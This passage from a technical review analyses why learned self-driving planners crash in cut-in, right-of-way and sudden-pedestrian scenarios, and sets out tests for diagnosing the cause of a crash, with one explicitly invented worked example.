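Scoring helped UniAD and VAD in all three groups but made TFv6 worse at emergency braking. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to the experts the policies imitated. UniAD and VAD learned from Think2Drive, a driver trained by reinforcement learning, while TFv6 learned from a version of the rule-based PDM-Lite. When the researchers ran each expert three times through the same hard-braking scenario, PDM-Lite's speed was identical every time, while Think2Drive's had an average standard deviation of 3.02 m/s. An inconsistent expert, such as a human driver, gives a cloned policy more conflicting actions to average, so scoring has more to improve.

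The scores alone achieve less than the table suggests, because the method also replaces the network's planning part. In a test on ten routes, adding the scores to UniAD's original planning part lowered its driving score from 45.12 to 40.50. Other evidence for scoring is mixed. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues note that criteria such as collision avoidance brought Hydra-NeXt only marginal gains over imitation, and that SparseDriveV2 got its best results from imitation scores alone.

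### Cut-ins followed by hard braking

Recent tests suggest that ordinary cut-ins are no longer a serious problem for some learned planners, but that cut-ins followed by hard braking are. Zeng and colleagues tested Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner in closed loop on 62 avoidable cut-ins built from nuScenes scenes. Both planners receive the positions of other road users instead of camera images. Zeng and colleagues did not optimise the attacks against either planner.

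When another vehicle cut in at a short distance, Flow Planner failed in 9% of runs and Diffusion Planner in 2%. When the vehicle also braked to a standstill, the failure rates rose to 58% and 15%. In every failure on this harder version, the planner hit the braking vehicle and was at fault. The planners may have braked too gently or failed to anticipate that the vehicle would stop. Failing to notice it was probably not the main difficulty, since both planners handled most of the ordinary cut-ins.

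*One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) reports a similar pattern for two diffusion-based planners in 25 selected scenarios, where an adversary cut in and then braked. When the gap was small, one planner often reacted too late and crashed, while the other sometimes braked harder and avoided the collision. Both struggled at intersections, where braking alone can't always resolve a conflict with crossing traffic.

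Training with a reward doesn't necessarily help planners handle cut-ins. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) describes a test of 42 scripted cut-ins, each inserted into 200 scenes. The base diffusion planner's plans collided in 17.0% of cases, compared with 39.8% for a version further trained on a reward. In four scripts with a decelerating vehicle ahead, all four models tested had collision rates between 48% and 67%. The test checked each plan against a projected path for the inserted vehicle, so the planners could not revise their plans as the vehicle moved. The three-second history they received also showed the vehicle travelling at constant speed one lane over, which may have given them little warning of a cut-in.

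The response a policy is shown in training matters as much as the attack. Zeng and colleagues continued training Diffusion Planner on a mix of its original data and generated highway scenes in which a vehicle cut in or the lead vehicle braked. They tested it on 616 other critical scenes, and on the unaltered versions of those scenes to measure how much more slowly it now drove.

| Scenes added to the training data | Failures in critical scenes | Change in distance covered in unaltered scenes |
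|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | – |
| Unaltered scenes | 40.5% | +1.3 points |
| Attacks, with the smallest response that avoids a crash | 34.0% | −1.1 points |
| Attacks, with a response that keeps a 1.5-second headway | 26.7% | −3.7 points |
| The same, with harder braking by the lead vehicle | 24.2% | −4.2 points |

Distance is a percentage of what the recorded driver covered, and changes are relative to the planner with no added scenes. Zeng and colleagues selected the critical scenes partly because that planner failed or nearly failed in them, so the first row, unlike the others, looks worse than it should. Demonstrations that kept a larger gap prevented many more failures than demonstrations of narrow escapes from nearly the same attacks, but they also made the planner slower in ordinary traffic.

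The extra data improved DiffusionDrive's results on Challenger but not on NeuroNCAP, possibly because Seyam and colleagues used the recorded path as the target, which did not react to the adversary. However, the same kind of data did help SparseDrive.

### Vehicles that take the right of way

A car that crosses a junction when the ego vehicle has priority poses much the same problem as a cut-in, except that the car comes from the side. In CARLA's standard scenarios, only emergency vehicles do this.

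SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided more often in Fail2Drive's RightOfWay class, where Gerstenecker and colleagues replaced the emergency vehicle with an ordinary car. Both policies appear to have learned that only emergency vehicles ignore the right of way. PlanT 2.0 is a privileged planner, so it had the information it needed to detect the approaching car. In a cut-in, the equivalent failure is not predicting that the other car will enter the lane.

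Two design choices in PlanT 2.0 probably made this shortcut easier to learn. Gerstenecker and colleagues gave emergency vehicles their own object class with separate input weights, so what the planner learns about an ambulance need not carry over to a car. They also added rules to stop the expert from crossing ahead of an emergency vehicle, which it had sometimes done when it could clear the junction before the vehicle arrived. Yielding to an ambulance is sensible behaviour, but the change removed examples in which the right action depended on the vehicle's speed and distance and not just on its type.

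Ordinary cars without the right of way nearly always stop in the training data, so relying on them to stop lowers a policy's training error. An adversary can exploit this by driving an ordinary car through a red light.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Gerstenecker and colleagues give no separate collision rate for the RightOfWay class. Zeng and colleagues tested Diffusion Planner on turning conflicts built from nuScenes scenes, and its failure rate was 50 percentage points higher than in the unaltered scenes. But they tested only four such scenarios, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 100 points.

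## Failure to brake for sudden pedestrians

A pedestrian can give a driving policy less warning than another vehicle cutting in, which has to drift sideways first. The pedestrian can step out from behind a parked van, be in view for about a second before reaching the car's path, and stop or turn back within one stride.

Recordings also contain few people stepping into the road. *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) counts what made a rule-based expert brake in its CARLA training data. Pedestrians caused 457 of the 7,158 cases (6.4%), vehicles 4,653 and bicycles 2,048. Real recordings probably contain even fewer pedestrian cases. In a 2026 project, students at Carnegie Mellon University put the share of nuPlan training samples with jaywalkers or unguarded obstacles below 0.01%.

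In Fail2Drive, Gerstenecker and colleagues point out a further bias in CARLA, whose current scenarios include pedestrians only when they matter to the test. A policy therefore gets little practice at distinguishing a person about to cross from one just standing there.

### How much warning a stop requires

Dividing the stopping distance by the speed gives the shortest time to collision at which a car can still stop:

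$$\frac{d}{v}=t_d+\frac{v}{2a}$$

With a delay $t_d$ of 0.5 seconds and braking $a$ of 6 m/s², a car can stop in time only if the pedestrian appears at least 0.9 seconds ahead at 5 m/s, or 1.3 seconds ahead at 10 m/s. During the delay, a policy that receives 10 images a second gets about five that show the pedestrian, and a copycat policy responds wrongly to these images.

Students at Carnegie Mellon University tested RAP, a camera-based planner, in open loop by inserting jaywalkers into front-camera images. They used 144 edited scenes at each speed and counted a response as correct if the planned path stopped before the pedestrian. The table shows their results alongside the distance a car needs to stop after a 0.5-second delay. The middle braking rate, 4.84 m/s², is the hardest braking they found in 103,173 nuPlan training scenes.

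| Speed | Stop at 3 m/s² | Stop at 4.84 m/s² | Stop at 6 m/s² | Correct stops by RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m/s | 3.0 m | 2.4 m | 2.3 m | 48.6% |
| 7.5 m/s | 13.1 m | 9.6 m | 8.4 m | 7.6% |
| 13.1 m/s | 35.2 m | 24.3 m | 20.9 m | Almost none |

The students say that stopping was physically possible in every scene at 3 m/s, so RAP's failures in about half of those scenes were avoidable. They don't report the pedestrians' distances or say whether stopping was possible in every scene at 7.5 m/s, so some failures at that speed may have been unavoidable.

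The failures have been attributed to the lack of hard braking in the training data. That could matter at 7.5 m/s, but it is a weak explanation at 3 m/s, where even gentle braking stops the car within 3 metres. The lack of jaywalkers in the data fits the low-speed failures better.

The students' strongest argument that RAP could have stopped is also doubtful. When they set the planner's input to show the car already braking at 2 m/s², the share of correct stops at 3 m/s rose from 48.6% to 96.5%. But a car braking at that rate from 3 m/s stops in 2.25 metres whether or not anyone is in the road. RAP may simply have continued the braking in its input, and the students report no control test without a pedestrian.

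Weak braking also occurs in a system trained on far more real driving. In one closed-loop case from Ren and colleagues' reconstructed takeovers, a pedestrian entered the path of their production model, which braked at no more than about 2.5 m/s² and hit the pedestrian. After retraining, the model braked earlier, reached about 3.8 m/s², and yielded. Both figures are well below the limit of tyre friction, so the original model could have braked harder.

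### Rendered pedestrians in open loop

*Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, covering seven end-to-end planners. The researchers trained a generator of pedestrian paths on ordinary nuScenes traffic and then on 422 conflict scenes from traffic videos. A controller aims the pedestrian at a point on the recorded vehicle's future path and corrects the aim every 0.4 seconds. The researchers animated a human figure along each path and rendered it into reconstructed nuScenes scenes. The pedestrians target the recorded vehicle rather than any particular planner, so all seven planners faced the same 88 scenes.

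The table shows averages over the seven planners on the same reconstructed scenes, before and after the change. The overall score is HDScore, a composite from the HUGSIM simulator.

| Measure | Original scenes | With dangerous pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 88.8 | 47.4 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Comfort | 96.4 | 96.0 |
| Time to collision | 91.6 | 82.1 |
| No collision | 96.9 | 84.0 |
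| Route completion | 96.9 | 60.3 |

The planners still kept to the road, but more of their plans ran into the pedestrian or came too close. The comfort score did not drop as it normally would with emergency braking, so the planners probably seldom planned any.

The fall in the overall score exaggerates the problem. HUGSIM multiplies the other components by route completion, and the drop in route completion alone would lower the average from 88.8 to about 55. But the car never leaves its recorded path in an open-loop test, so Liu and colleagues instead treated the route as ending at the first moment when a plan would collide within half a second.

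By that moment, the recorded car may already have passed the last point at which the planner could stop. A planner that would have braked two seconds earlier had no opportunity to do so. Six of the seven planners had route completion between 60.7% and 63.7%, which suggests that the substitute mostly reflects when the pedestrian reached the recorded car. The no-collision score is better evidence, although it also includes moments when it was too late to stop. Liu and colleagues don't report checking whether each scene was solvable.

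### Jaywalkers in closed loop

*Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tests SimLingo and a version of TFv6 with three cameras, lidar and radar. The policies carry out their plans in scripted CARLA scenarios. Ten routes have jaywalkers or a pedestrian at an intersection, and on another fifteen, vehicles, buildings or corners hide pedestrians or other vulnerable road users.

| Policy | Routes with a collision, jaywalking | Routes with a collision, hidden road users |
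|---|---|---|
| TFv6 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 15 |
| SimLingo | 5 of 10 | 6 of 15 |

These numbers are too small to rank the two policies. They also need some caution because the published success and collision rates add up to more than 100% for both policies in both groups, which should be impossible since a successful route has no infractions. Even so, the collision counts are high for policies that score about 95 and 85 on Bench2Drive.

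In one example, a child runs across the road on a stormy night. TFv6 had the child in view for 1.2 seconds before impact, but it alternated between braking and accelerating and hit the child at 20.7 km/h. By the formula above, a car travelling at up to 30 km/h can stop with 1.2 seconds of warning, so steady braking might well have prevented the crash.

SimLingo had the child in view for only 0.65 seconds before hitting the child at 35.9 km/h. At that speed, a half-second delay before braking uses up most of the available distance, and braking at 6 m/s² over the rest would have lowered the impact speed only to about 33 km/h. SimLingo's main mistake was probably driving too fast on a dark, wet road before the child came into view.

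Standard test routes seldom include pedestrians who appear with so little warning. Li and colleagues found that on V2Xverse, a CARLA benchmark, the car is typically still 35 metres from the crossing point when a pedestrian starts to walk towards its path. They staged harder scenarios with a distance of about 12 metres, including 40 where a pedestrian stepped out from behind a kiosk, truck or van. Their system, an imitation-learned planner with a separate safety check and access to roadside sensors, collided in 11 of those 40.

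They attribute most of these collisions to a lack of time. In nine of the eleven, the pedestrian entered the lane about one second after becoming visible, while a full stop from 5 m/s takes 1.1 seconds with their assumed delay of 0.3 seconds. But because the car slows as it brakes, it stops within 3.6 metres under the same assumptions, and a car one second away at 5 m/s has 5 metres left. Some of these crashes may therefore have been avoidable.

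The pedestrians in these scenarios followed a script and never reacted to the car. Across all 72 staged scenarios, the system had 13 collisions with pedestrians. In nine of them, the pedestrian hit the side of the moving car, which a real person would often have avoided by stopping.

### Slowing for the parked van instead of the person

A policy can avoid hitting hidden pedestrians without learning to brake for them. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Luo, Sheng and colleagues added a parked vehicle and a pedestrian emerging from behind it to reconstructed nuScenes scenes. They paired each scene with a version that had the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian.

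They kept only scenes that a careful driver could handle. Their rule-based expert slows to 4 m/s before passing the parked vehicle and sees the pedestrian at a time to collision of $d$ seconds, which is $4d$ metres away. It travels 2 metres during a half-second delay and stops 1 metre short, so it has to brake at

$$a=\frac{4^2}{2(4d-3)}=\frac{8}{4d-3}\ \text{m/s}^2$$

For the times they used, 1.1 to 2 seconds, this ranges from 5.7 down to 1.6 m/s².

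Luo and colleagues trained three planners on the expert's driving in such scenes over five rounds, generating more scenes of the kinds each planner still got wrong. AutoVLA and ReCogDrive build on networks that process both images and language, while LAW is a conventional end-to-end planner. In open-loop tests, the share of collision-free plans rose from 39.0% to 76.5% for ReCogDrive and from 26.1% to 57.9% for AutoVLA.

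Most of this improvement came from slowing down before the parked vehicle. A separate score, from 0 to 1, measures extra braking after the pedestrian appears by comparing the plans in each pair of scenes. It rose only from 0.045 to 0.185 for ReCogDrive and from 0.090 to 0.115 for AutoVLA. The difference may come from the demonstrations, in which the expert slows before the parked vehicle in both scenes of every pair but brakes for a person in only one, so the parked vehicle is the more frequent cue.

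Slowing near a parked van is sensible, but it won't help when a pedestrian steps out where nothing hides them. It can also turn into slowing everywhere. When Luo and colleagues trained ReCogDrive without the matching pedestrian-free scenes, the share of plans without a collision rose from 75.1% to 94.4%, so this version would have seemed safer if judged by collisions alone. But its progress score in scenes without a pedestrian fell from 0.669 to 0.224, and its braking response fell to 0.035.

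Closed-loop results differed sharply from open-loop results. The table covers 163 scenes with a pedestrian. A safe passage means the car got past the crossing point without a collision or any other event that ended the run.

| Planner | Training | Hit the pedestrian | Passed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Original | 35.6% | 59.5% |
| AutoVLA | Open-loop rounds added | 74.9% | 22.7% |
| AutoVLA | Closed-loop rounds added | 12.3% | 78.5% |
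| ReCogDrive | Original | 43.6% | 15.3% |
| ReCogDrive | Open-loop rounds added | 9.8% | 42.9% |
| ReCogDrive | Closed-loop rounds added | 4.9% | 85.9% |
| LAW | Original | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LAW | Open-loop rounds added | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| LAW | Closed-loop rounds added | 1.8% | 42.3% |

AutoVLA's collision rate more than doubled after training that had improved its open-loop plans. LAW originally hit nobody because it hardly moved.

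Luo and colleagues also ran ReCogDrive in a full-size car on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The original version got past the dummy without the safety driver having to brake in one of five trials, the version with open-loop training in four, and the version with closed-loop training in two. The open-loop version was moving more slowly when the dummy appeared (a median of 2.87 m/s, compared with 3.98 m/s for the original), which again suggests that it slowed early. Five trials are too few to show how large the improvement is.

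### A stopping point that moves with the speed limit

PlanT 2.0 can brake for a pedestrian but still plan to stop in the wrong place. In a scene with a crossing pedestrian, Gerstenecker and colleagues changed only the speed limit in the planner's input, from 50 to 100 and then 120 km/h. As the limit rose, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian.

The positions of the pedestrian and the car stayed the same, so a higher speed limit should not have changed where the car needed to stop. But PlanT 2.0 doesn't receive its own speed as an input, and Gerstenecker and colleagues think it infers the speed from the limit instead. In the training data, cars on faster roads usually travel faster and need longer to stop, so this estimate is often right.

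The error matters because the planner's waypoints carry an assumed speed. PlanT 2.0 predicts one every quarter of a second, and its controller takes the target speed from the distance between the third and fourth. Suppose the planner assumes that the car is doing 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and plans to brake at 8 m/s². The speed between those two waypoints, about 0.9 seconds ahead, is then

$$13.9-8\times0.875=6.9\ \text{m/s}$$

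This target makes the controller brake hard if the car is actually travelling at 13.9 m/s, but accelerate towards the pedestrian if the car has already slowed to 4 m/s.

A better controller can't fully solve this, because the plan itself is based on the wrong speed. Gerstenecker and colleagues suggest either adding the speed to the input, which has the drawbacks described for inertia, or adding a separate output that signals emergency braking. They tested one scene by editing inputs and didn't execute the plans, so the result shows the mechanism but not how often it causes a crash.

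### Pedestrians who walk in the lane

In Fail2Drive's scripted PedestriansOnRoad scenarios, a small group walks along the lane ahead of the car. The car should follow at a safe distance or overtake when the road is clear. Many policies came too close and hit the group when it paused, while HiP-AD sometimes tried to overtake, with mixed results.

SimLingo did especially badly, hitting pedestrians in 87% of runs. The harmonic mean of its driving score and success rate fell to 19.68, from 98.50 on the paired routes, which have no hazard. As with the blocked roads, the score fell partly because the task is harder.

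SimLingo did plan to slow down for the group of pedestrians, but its text explanation often named a car or cyclist that wasn't there. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that what policies learn about following vehicles doesn't carry over to people. This is plausible, since a policy that relies on the car ahead needing several metres to stop would leave too small a gap for a pedestrian, who can stop almost at once.

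A car at walking pace needs only a small gap to stop safely. It can stop within about 0.9 metres at 1.5 m/s, compared with about 4.6 metres at 5 m/s. A policy that hits a group of pedestrians when they pause must have left almost no gap, still been driving much faster than they were walking, or reacted slowly.

Crossing pedestrians caused fewer problems in Fail2Drive. The class in which they emerge from behind unfamiliar objects belongs to the longitudinal category, where performance fell only slightly. The four strongest policies had evidently learned to brake for something crossing the road, even if they hadn't learned to share a lane with pedestrians.

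### Missed detection or failure to act

The clearest failures to act come from planners that receive other road users' positions directly. PlanT 2.0 received the crossing pedestrian's position and still misplaced its stopping point. *RAPiD* (2026) shows another case from interPlan, a closed-loop benchmark of rare situations. Diffusion Planner planned a path through a jaywalker, didn't correct it in time, and hit the pedestrian. The evidence for this case is a single illustrated scene in a paper that proposes a competing planner.

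Even a privileged planner such as PlanT 2.0 can lack information about pedestrians. Its input includes them only while they are moving, because it would otherwise wait for a pedestrian scripted to wait for the car. A person standing at the kerb is therefore missing from the input until they start to walk, and anyone who pauses in the lane disappears from it. These gaps may have contributed to PlanT 2.0's collisions in PedestriansOnRoad.

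The evidence is weaker for camera-based policies. Sahu and colleagues checked by eye when the child became visible in the images, which doesn't prove that either policy detected the child. Liu and colleagues report no detection rates. Seyam and colleagues found that DiffusionDrive had usually detected the vehicle it hit in NeuroNCAP, but those tests contain no pedestrians, and the result may not apply to them because they are smaller and harder to see.

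The students who tested RAP found that it stopped correctly for 29.5% of pedestrian groups but only 12.8% of single pedestrians. That difference might be expected if RAP often missed a lone pedestrian, though the students say its failure was not perceptual. They checked whether the image-processing part of the network registers traffic signs, but report no such check for pedestrians.

Missed detection is easiest to show with unusual body shapes. When Gerstenecker and colleagues replaced Fail2Drive's pedestrians with animals, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often misclassified or ignored pigs and crocodiles. They were more likely to detect deer and zebras, whose legs look somewhat human. The policies might also misclassify or miss a child who is crouching or riding a scooter, but the test didn't include either case.

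After training by Luo and colleagues, LAW's braking response rose from 0.035 to 0.550, far above that of AutoVLA or ReCogDrive, so the rendered pedestrians were visible enough for at least one camera-based planner to learn from. The weaker responses of the other two would fit the copycat problem, because they receive data on the car's own motion and LAW does not. But the training also left their image-processing parts unchanged, so if those parts barely registered a pedestrian, the rest of each network had little to learn from.

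## How to tell which cause lies behind a crash

A car that hits a vehicle cutting in may have failed to detect it. It may also have detected the vehicle but had no suitable training example, relied on a misleading cue, or averaged between braking and driving on. The collision can look the same in all four cases, but the remedies differ. For example, a policy that relies on a misleading cue will still do so with a better camera, and more demonstrations won't help if the policy can't detect the hazard.

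No single test separates these causes, but several together can rule most of them out. The table applies only to solvable scenarios, since an unavoidable crash isn't evidence of a flaw in the policy.

| Test | One possible result | The opposite result |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether the policy detected the other road user in time | Not detected, or badly misplaced: missed detection is likely | Detected: the fault is probably in the forecast or the plan |
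| Keep the scene but change the ego vehicle's past motion or reported speed | The plan continues the altered motion: copying contributed | The plan fails in the same way: copying is unlikely |
| Remove or replace one road user or object | An irrelevant change alters the plan: shortcut | Removing the hazard itself changes nothing: the policy wasn't responding to it |
| Put the ego vehicle back on the expert's path before the crash | No crash: the policy's own drift or timing contributed | Another crash: the traffic is enough to cause it |
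| Measure how far the state is from the training data | Far: missing data is plausible | Near: a shortcut or averaging is more likely |
| Look at every candidate plan, or at the probability of each speed | The plan falls between braking and driving on: averaging | All the candidates are unsafe: a better choice among them wouldn't help |
| Add data of the missing kind, retrain and retest | Fewer crashes than after extra ordinary training: the data supplied something the policy lacked | No difference: the cause is elsewhere, or the data was unsuitable |

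### Detected, but not acted on

Detection is usually the easiest to check, because many end-to-end planners output a list of the objects they detect. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that, across four planners, 10.6% to 20.7% of collisions involved an undetected object and 71% to 85% a detected one. The collisions with detected objects include both wrong forecasts and plans that collided despite a correct forecast. Seyam and colleagues found a lower share of missed detections, roughly 4%, so the share evidently depends on the planner, the test and the definition of "detected".

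If a planner doesn't list its detections, a tester can train a small classifier on the network's internal features to check whether they register an obstacle. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo et al., 2026) did this for Alpamayo 1.5, using pairs of CARLA scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle. Given one scene with the obstacle and one without, the classifier scored the scene with the obstacle higher 99.8% of the time. Yet in open loop, the model planned a path into the obstacle in every scene where the obstacle was 8 to 12 metres away.

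Like a detection, the classifier's success doesn't prove that the planner used the information. The information may also have been too coarse. When Cercola and colleagues used averaged features to estimate the obstacle's distance in unfamiliar places, the average error was 3.28 metres. Keeping track of where in the image each feature came from reduced the error to 2.21 metres, which is still large for an obstacle 8 metres away.

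A planner might also be unable to produce a hard stop. To test this, Cercola and colleagues gave the planning process the obstacle's true position and nudged each plan towards stopping short of it, without changing the network. The share of plans that ran into the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and all the remaining failures were at 8 metres, where a car or truck left no room to stop. They conclude that the model can brake but doesn't connect the hazard to its plan. But the nudges act directly on the plan, so they may produce stops that the network would never generate by itself.

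### Changing the ego vehicle's motion

The frozen-image test by Chuang and colleagues is a good template for detecting copying because it keeps the current image the same. Cercola and colleagues tried a cruder version on 120 recorded clips. Removing the ego vehicle's motion history changed how far ahead Alpamayo 1.5 planned to drive about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

A large effect of speed on the planned distance is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because a car travelling at 15 m/s should plan to cover more ground than one travelling at 5 m/s. The more important question is whether a hazard also affects the plan. In 273 real scenes with a stationary object ahead, the planned distance had a correlation of 0.645 with the car's speed and 0.009 with the distance to the object. But most of these objects were cars parked at the kerb that required no braking, so a good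 driver might show a similar pattern.

Changing the motion can also make a policy look safer for the wrong reason. When Cercola and colleagues repeatedly gave the same frame to VaVAM, a video-based planner, none of its plans ran into the obstacle, but only because they had become too short to reach it.

### Removing or replacing one road user

A stronger test changes the hazard and keeps the ego vehicle's starting motion the same. In closed-loop reconstructions of real drives, Cercola and colleagues either let the lead vehicle continue as recorded or stopped it at a point on its recorded path. In 24 scenes, the ego vehicle had to brake to avoid the stopped vehicle. Alpamayo 1.5 hit it in 13 of them, compared with none when the lead vehicle drove on. It slowed by only about 2 m/s.

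The model therefore responded to the stopped vehicle, but too weakly, and the test doesn't show why. Cercola and colleagues note that recorded driving contains very few moments when a moving car must brake for a stationary obstacle in its path, so a shortage of such examples could explain the weak response just as well as a learned preference for continuing at the current speed.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) removed a pedestrian from camera images and compared the plans of six policies with and without that person. In most of the 246 NAVSIM scenes, the recorded car was stationary and had no reason to react, so the study also set the reported speed to 4 and 8 m/s. This gave 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of that person's later path. Seeing the pedestrian moved the plan and increased the clearance by at least half a metre each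 in only 15 of these cases (1.9%).

These tests were open loop, but they show that a changed plan isn't necessarily safer. At the recorded speeds, the plan clearly changed in 121 cases when the policy saw the pedestrian. The clearance increased in 43 of these and decreased in 42. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) describes similar responses to inserted hazards, including plans that move in the wrong direction or not far enough.

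Edited images may themselves be unfamiliar to the policy, so a change in the plan could come from the editing. Yang and colleagues used three controls:

- A separate detector still found the pedestrian in only 8.5% of the edited images.
- Pasting the same kind of retouched patch onto empty road changed the plans by 5% to 17% as much as removing a pedestrian did.
- Darkening the image to resemble night, with the pedestrian still there, changed the plans of all six policies more than removing the pedestrian did.

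The last result is a reason to be cautious about small effects. If a harmless change in lighting moves a plan by a metre, a half-metre change after an object disappears doesn't show that the object mattered. For planners that start from random noise, the tester must also use the same noise for the plans before and after the change, as Yang and colleagues did with DiffusionDrive.

One edited frame from one crash is rarely enough to identify the cause. Yang and colleagues needed at most 14 frames per policy to establish that lighting had a larger effect than the pedestrian. They estimate that it would take 57 to 1,326 frames to show whether a policy responds usefully to the pedestrian, because few scenes require a response.

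Closed-loop tests avoid some of these problems. Gerstenecker and colleagues use paired routes that change a whole scenario in the simulator, so they don't need retouching, and the changed-goal benchmark by Zhou and colleagues keeps the car's past and changes only its destination. If a test uses reconstructed images, it is useful to check the images separately. Lin and colleagues found that three policies had nearly the same open-loop error on real nuScenes images and on reconstructions of them, so poor image quality is unlikely to explain much of the larger error they measured in closed loop. However, this check covers only ordinary scenes seen from the recorded path, and images may look worse when the car has swerved away from it.

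### Going back before the crash

To find out whether a crash came from the policy's earlier drift off the expert's path, a tester can put the ego vehicle back on that path, at the expert's speed, and let the policy drive from there. If the restart comes too late, every policy will crash, so the test can't show whether drift was the cause.

*CounterPlay* (2026) describes this problem for a policy that learned by driving against copies of itself rather than by imitation. Retrying from a late state in the same driving style failed, but retrying from an earlier state in other styles could succeed. Restarting four, three, two and one seconds before the crash would show roughly when it became unavoidable. Zhong and colleagues estimate a similar point by simulating possible escapes.

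The tester should also adjust the other vehicle so that it still cuts in with the same gap and time to collision. Otherwise the two vehicles may miss each other by luck.

### Distance from the training data

A simple way to look for missing data is to count training examples similar to the crash, such as cut-ins that begin less than 6 metres ahead. The tester must know which details of the crash matter to do this. A more general method is to measure how unusual the network's internal features are.

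In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) compress these features to 128 numbers and fit a statistical model of how often each combination occurs in training. The novelty score of a new frame is the negative logarithm of its probability density under this model, so rare combinations score high.

Novelty is an imperfect predictor of failure. Advani and colleagues tested the novelty score on LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes from camera images. A frame with a large mapping error scored higher than a frame without one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier trained on known errors, using the same features, reached 77%. The score can flag unusual states that are harmless, and it can miss a dangerous state if the features barely capture what makes it dangerous.

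Other signals may be more informative than internal features. For VAD, a classifier that used only the car's state, the navigation command and the planned path ranked large planning errors correctly 92% of the time, compared with 87% for one that used the internal planning features. Errors were measured as distance from the recorded path, so the result doesn't show how well either classifier would predict crashes.

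### Looking at the rejected plans

Averaging is easiest to recognise in a planner that gives a probability for each speed. If the planner assigns high probability to both stopping and 30 km/h but the car drives at 15 km/h, the controller has averaged them. If the planner outputs a single path, the tester can compare the planned distance with the distances the expert drove in similar scenes. Averaging is likely if the planned distance lies between two that the expert often chose but is one the expert almost never chose.

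When a planner proposes several paths, a tester can narrow down the cause of a crash by checking whether any of them was safe. *FlowR2A* reports how many of its planner's 60 proposals failed in each of four example crashes or near misses. In one, the planner picked an unsafe path although it had proposed feasible ones, so the fault was in the selection. If all 60 had been unsafe, the tester would have to look at the detections and the training data instead.

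### An illustration: a late cut-in

The following crash and its results are invented. The crash resembles one involving parked cars that Gerstenecker and colleagues found in PlanT 2.0, but the policy here uses cameras and receives several past images.

The policy approaches a row of parked cars at 10 m/s and slows to 2.5 m/s, although none of them has moved. One of the cars then pulls out 5 metres ahead, and the policy accelerates into it. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², the policy could have stopped within about 1.8 metres, so the crash was avoidable.

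The policy detected the parked car in every frame of the last three seconds, with an error of less than half a metre, so a missed detection is unlikely. Copying is also unlikely, because the plan hardly changes when the past images are replaced with ones from a car driving steadily at 10 m/s, and a policy that copied its past motion would probably have kept crawling. All the candidate plans accelerate, which makes both averaging and a bad choice between plans less likely.

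The tester then rearranges all the parked cars except the one that pulls out. The early slowdown disappears, so the policy had apparently learned to recognise the arrangement. The policy brakes in time when the tester puts it back on the expert's path at 10 m/s and the car pulls out 20 metres ahead, as it did in training. The training data contains hundreds of cut-ins at that distance but none at less than 6 metres.

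Two causes remain, the shortcut and the lack of late cut-ins in the training data. To test both, the tester trains four versions with equal amounts of additional data and runs each one 100 times:

| Additional data | Crashes in 100 runs (invented) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 80 |
| The same rows of parked cars, with none pulling out | 20 |
| Late cut-ins with correct braking | 15 |
| Half of each of the last two | 5 |

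Compared with ordinary traffic data, the data aimed at the shortcut prevents 60 of the 80 crashes, and the data with late cut-ins prevents 65. These add up to more than 80 because most of the crashes needed both causes, so removing either one was enough to prevent them. It would therefore be wrong to say that the shortcut caused 60 of the crashes and missing data caused the other 20.

### What retraining on KING's attacks revealed

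Hanselmann and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind. They collected about 300 solvable KING attacks on AIM-BEV, kept 20% for testing, and used the expert's escapes from the rest as training data. They also tested each version of the policy on the hand-crafted intersection scenarios, which are set in a town not used for any of the attacks. The table shows closed-loop collision rates.

| Further training on | Held-out attacks | Hand-crafted intersections |
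|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 17.5% |
| Ordinary traffic | 57.1% | 19.5% |
| Escapes from attacks | 28.6% | 6.1% |
| Both | 28.6% | 8.1% |

The first rate is 100% because the researchers kept only attacks that had succeeded. More training on ordinary traffic then cut it to 57%, although this data contained no new hazards. The policy's collision rate at the hand-crafted intersections rose slightly, so it had not become better at avoiding collisions in general.

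Timing is the likely explanation, because the replayed adversaries followed fixed paths. Suppose two cars, each 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, cross at right angles at 8 m/s. Each takes $(4.5+1.8)/8\approx0.8$ seconds to clear the other's path, so they collide only if they arrive within about 0.8 seconds of each other. A policy that drives a little faster or slower after retraining can miss the adversary without reacting to it.

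Many of the crashes KING found were therefore specific to one policy's path and timing. The weakness behind them may remain, and a new attack fitted to the retrained policy, as in *ARC*, might well produce a collision at the same junction.

Ordinary training is therefore the right baseline for the escapes, so the relevant drop is from 57% to 29%, not from 100%. Some of that drop could come from a change in driving style, but the collision rate at the hand-crafted intersections fell by more than half as well. Nobody had fitted those scenarios to AIM-BEV's path, so the improvement there is better evidence that the policy had learned to avoid other vehicles.

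AIM-BEV doesn't rely on detection, but the new data could still have helped in three ways. The escapes added states that were new to the policy. They included vehicles that didn't yield as usual, which would weaken a shortcut such as "cars at junctions stop". They also contained more braking, which would shift an averaged plan towards lower speeds. All three explanations predict fewer collisions, so the result doesn't distinguish between them.

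### Shared and planner-specific failures

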